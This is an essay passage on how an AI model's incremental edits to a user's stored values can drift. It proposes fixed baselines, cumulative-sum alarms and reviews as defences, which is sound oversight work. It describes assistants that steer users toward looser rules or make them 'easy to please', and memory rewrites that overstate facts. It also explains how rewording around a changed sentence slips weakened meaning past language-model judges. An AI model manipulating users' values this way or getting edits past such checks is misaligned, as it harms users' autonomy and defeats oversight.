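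Rewriting can also make a statement stronger. In *Memory Is a Derivation*, Liu and Zhao (2026) give an example in which a woman "aspires" to set up a sports academy, but the stored memory says she is "actively building" it. They also followed memories through repeated rewriting and checked whether each one kept an event's status from the conversation (planned, uncertain or already real). At first, 12% to 16% of memories had the status wrong, depending on the model. By the fourth round, 78% to 93% did. Other conditions also changed between rounds, so rewriting may not account for the whole rise. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) illustrates the same danger with a mild preference that becomes stronger with each retelling, and proposes regularly checking the current memory against a record that nobody can alter.

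### Forty one-point edits

Suppose we could measure meaning on a scale of 100 points and each edit moved Ines's statement one point. Forty edits in the same direction would move it 40 points. If each edit were equally likely to loosen or tighten the statement, most would cancel out, and the statement would typically end up about 6 points (the square root of 40) from where it started.

A reviewer who flags only single edits larger than 5 points would flag nothing in either series. The reviewer could instead compare each new version with a baseline, an earlier version that Ines considered in full. With the same 5-point limit, this comparison would flag the one-way series at the sixth edit.

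It will often flag the random series too, because in about 69% of them the statement is more than 5 points from the baseline at some stage in the forty edits. These flags aren't really false alarms, since the statement has moved and agents are acting on it, but they don't show that anything is pushing it.

In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page published a test for detecting a persistent shift in a series of measurements, now called the cumulative-sum test. Factories use it to detect when a machine has slipped slightly out of adjustment, even though no single part looks defective. For Ines, the software would keep a running total that starts at zero. After each edit, it would add the number of points the edit loosened her statement by, subtract a small allowance for noise, and reset the total to zero if it went negative. It would raise an alarm when the total passed a limit.

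With an allowance of half a point and a limit of 4, each one-point loosening adds 0.5 to the total and each one-point tightening subtracts 1.5. The total first exceeds the limit at the ninth loosening edit in a row.

| Check | Forty edits in one direction | Edits in random directions |
|---|---|---|
| A single edit above 5 points | Never flags | Never flags |
| More than 5 points from the baseline | Flags at the sixth edit | Flags about 69% of series of forty |
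| Cumulative sum above 4 | Flags at the ninth edit | Flags once in about 770 edits, on average |

The cumulative sum is slower than the baseline check here, but it is faster when the statement has first moved the other way. If Ines had tightened her rules by 5 points in January, the assistant's loosening edits would have to undo that change before they added any distance from the baseline. The baseline check would then not flag anything until the eleventh loosening edit, while the cumulative sum would still flag the ninth.

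Software could also run the test on all the edits the assistant proposes, including those Ines rejects. An alarm would then reflect the assistant's proposals rather than Ines's choices.

Balanced proposals can still produce drift if Ines accepts them unevenly. Suppose the assistant makes 100 one-point proposals, half loosening and half tightening, and she accepts 90% of the loosening ones and 60% of the tightening ones. That makes 45 loosening edits and 30 tightening edits, so her statement ends up 15 points looser. After 200 proposals it would be 30 points looser. Drift from chance alone grows only by a factor of about 1.4 when the number of edits doubles, so even a slight preference eventually outweighs it.

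She has reason to accept edits that loosen her rules more readily than edits that tighten them. On a Sunday night with unfinished slides, she can excuse herself under a looser rule but would be at fault under a stricter one. If the company then trained the assistant to make proposals that users accept, the proposals would start to favor looser rules.

### Nobody has a ruler for meaning

The weak step here is measuring edits in points, because nobody can say whether changing "keep" to "try to protect" counts as one point or twenty.

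*Same Change, Different Meaning* (Kaliutau, 2026) shows how easily an automated check can fail if it asks a language model whether two versions mean the same thing. Kaliutau made one change in each of 80 passages, such as "roughly" to "exactly" or "some streams" to "all streams". Four models judged whether the meaning had stayed the same, first when that was the only change, and then when another model had also reworded everything around the altered sentence.

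The judges wrongly approved the reworded passages far more often than the bare changes. DeepSeek V4 Flash, for example, wrongly approved 12 of 73 bare changes and 60 of 77 reworded passages. Across the four judges, the rate of wrong approvals rose by between 23 and 60 percentage points. In one case the judge flagged the altered word as a "minor 'often' to 'always' shift" but still approved the passage. So if an assistant weakened Ines's rule while tidying the paragraph around it, the change could pass a check that would have caught it on its own.

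Giving the judges a short checklist that covered certainty, frequency, scope and similar features helped a great deal. With the checklist, DeepSeek approved only 1 of 78 reworded passages. Kaliutau did not test how many faithful paraphrases judges using it would wrongly reject. Even a perfect judge of this kind would show only whether the meaning had changed, not by how much.

Decisions would make a better unit than points. Sample invitations can show Ines what one edit does. The software could also keep a fixed set of fifty invitations and run an agent on all of them after every edit. If the agent answers ten of them differently than it would under the baseline, the statement has moved 20 points out of 100. The software would have to rerun the baseline with the same agent each time, or an upgrade to the agent would look like a change in Ines. The set will also miss situations that nobody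 thought of, such as a job she hasn't taken yet.

### Five edits to one sentence

Ines begins with "I keep Sundays for my family, whatever the work." The assistant proposes five edits over two years and gives an honest reason for each.

| New version | The assistant's reason | What an agent may now accept on a Sunday |
|---|---|---|
| I keep Sundays for my family, except in a real emergency at work. | In March she took a call when the company's website was down, and said she was glad she had. | A call about a failed system |
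| I keep Sundays for my family unless work is urgent. | It is shorter and covers the same cases. | A meeting that a colleague has marked urgent |
| I keep Sundays for my family when work allows. | She said she was tired of deciding what counts as urgent. | Anything due on Monday |
| On Sundays I balance my family and my work. | She has worked part of most Sundays since the autumn. | A routine meeting, if the family has no plans |
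| On Sundays I finish my work and then relax with my family. | She said she enjoys the evening more once her work is done. | A routine meeting at ten, with the family lunch moved to the evening |

A reasonable person could accept any of these edits. The first is arguably an improvement, since Ines probably never meant to ignore an emergency. The last is based on something she said. But the final sentence reverses the priority in the original, which put family before work.

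The second edit weakens the rule more than its reason suggests. It replaces "real emergency", which describes an event, with "urgent", a label that anyone can put on an invitation. A reviewer who sees only the previous version will tend to ask whether the new wording is fair, and "urgent" looks like a fair substitute for "emergency". Compared with the original sentence, which had no exceptions, the same edit looks like a second exception.

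This works only if the baseline stays fixed. If the software treated every accepted edit as the new baseline, each comparison would again cover only one edit. Clicking "accept" should therefore put a sentence in force without making it the baseline for later edits.

### An edit that produces its own evidence

The reason for the fourth edit is that Ines has been working on Sundays. The second and third edits allowed her agent to accept Sunday work for her, and by then it has been doing so for months. Some of the evidence for the fourth edit is therefore a result of the earlier ones.

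Researchers have tested the first half of this loop, in which stored text changes what software does. *DRIFTLENS* (2026) reports that stored details about a user had a medium to large effect on how models reasoned about open-ended requests for advice. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026), biased memories changed how agents used their tools, and a small share of them had nearly as much effect as the full set. In the second half, an assistant infers what a person wants from what they do, which is how assistants' memories normally work. Nobody seems to have measured the whole loop with real users.

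The loop fades out if each edit leads to fewer extra working Sundays than prompted it, and accelerates if it leads to more. Suppose ten extra working Sundays in the record lead to an edit, and the edit leads to five more. Those five lead to two or three more, and so on, until the ten Sundays Ines herself chose to work have become about twenty. If ten instead led to twelve, the number would keep growing until she was working every Sunday. In either case, the assistant would find more support for its edits each time it checked the record.

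The assistant can weaken the loop by recording where its evidence came from. When Liu and Zhao audit a memory, they do not count earlier memories as independent support for it. The same rule should apply to events that result from a memory. If an agent booked the meeting, that Sunday should not count as evidence of what Ines wants.

This rule discards some information, because she could have cancelled the meeting and didn't. With her consent, the agent could follow the baseline on a few randomly chosen Sundays and decline all work on her behalf. If she still opened her laptop on those days, the habit would be her own. If she went to the park, the agent would have learned of a preference that its own bookings had obscured.

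### When values ought to change

The main objection to a baseline is that people's values change, and should. Ines may have written her sentence when her children were small. If they have since left home, software that keeps steering her back to it would be preserving values she no longer holds. Kanwal and Tran cite research showing that priorities shift with age. For example, adolescents care more about novelty and approval, and older people care more about close relationships.

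A baseline doesn't have to prevent the statement from changing, though. When the statement has moved too far from the baseline, the software asks Ines about it, and she can say that she has changed. Deciding what should count as a good answer is harder, because the assistant may have helped cause the change.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), by Micah Carroll and colleagues, states this problem mathematically. AI researchers usually describe what a person wants as a reward function, which scores each outcome, and train a system to score well. If the system can also alter the reward function, someone has to decide which version to use. An assistant judged by Ines's original values would have an incentive to resist every change in her, including good ones, while one judged by her final values would have an incentive to make her easy to please. Carroll and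 colleagues compare eight ways of setting the target and find that all of them either risk permitting undesirable influence or are too cautious to be practical.

Kanwal and Tran accept that influence is unavoidable and judge a change in values by how it came about. They add that some deliberate shaping is welcome, as when public health campaigns try to make people want to stop smoking. Asking whether Ines would have changed without the assistant wouldn't settle the matter, because nobody can observe what would have happened, and a demanding manager could gradually get her to give up her Sundays without any software.

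In *Aspiration* (2018), the philosopher Agnes Callard describes people who work at acquiring a value they don't yet fully have, a kind of change that is easy to mistake for drift. For example, someone might take a music appreciation class before they much enjoy classical music. They can't give a love of the music as their reason, because they are still trying to develop that love. They act on an incomplete reason and expect to understand it better later.

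On this view, Ines's original sentence may be an aspiration, written because she was bad at keeping Sundays and wanted to become someone who keeps them. The Sundays she worked would then be part of learning to keep them, as a music student's wandering attention is part of learning music. An assistant that treats every gap between a person's words and conduct as an error in the words would delete aspirations first.

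Callard's account can also help distinguish aspiration from drift, because only an aspiring person is trying to change. But anyone can later describe drift as growth, so a note dated before the change is better evidence than an explanation given afterward. If Ines wrote in January that she wanted to be less rigid about Sundays, a looser sentence in June looks like progress. If the record first mentions flexibility in the assistant's proposal, the change deserves more suspicion.

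None of these accounts gives a rule that software could use to sort good changes from bad ones. Kanwal and Tran's conditions come closest to something a designer could use, because they focus on how the change happened, and a good record can preserve part of that. Ines has to make the final judgement herself, and she needs a proper occasion to do it.

### Reaffirming the whole statement

The software could prompt Ines to reconsider her statement from scratch, for example once a year. She would first write what matters to her on a blank page. Then she would see the baseline beside the current version, along with every edit in between and who proposed it, and decide on each commitment separately. The result would become the new baseline, as with a restatement of the law, but it would also reset the alarms.

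That reset is dangerous if Ines confirms her statement without reading it. Suppose the statement drifts 10 points a year and the software raises an alarm at 15. Each January she scrolls to the bottom and clicks "still true", which resets the measurement to zero. After four years the statement is 40 points from the original, with no alarm and four confirmations on record. This is worse than having no review, because an agent would treat the current text as something she had carefully considered.

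Keeping every baseline would prevent part of this. If the software also compared the current version with the oldest one, the alarm would go off in the second year, whatever she had clicked. The software could then show her how much the statement had changed in total, and she might well reply that she intended the change. In that case, a sentence in her own words explaining why would be better evidence than another click.

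The review could also include a test she can fail. For each changed commitment, the software would show her the baseline and current sentences in random order, without dates or labels, and ask which she would want an agent to follow next Sunday. Picking the current sentence would be some evidence that she had changed. If she kept picking the old ones, the edits had probably gone further than she wanted. If she wasn't reading, she would pick old and new about equally often, but one or two changed commitments would be too few to show this.

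A test like this can't undo the influence of a text she has been reading for a year. Kanwal and Tran also cite evidence that making a choice can itself change what people prefer, mostly when their initial preference was weak. That is another reason to start with the blank page.

In years when she ignores the request, the software should leave her own sentences in force and let the machine-drafted edits that loosened them expire. If she really had changed, her agent would soon decline a Sunday meeting she wanted, and she would notice and correct it. She might never notice if the agent accepted too many meetings.
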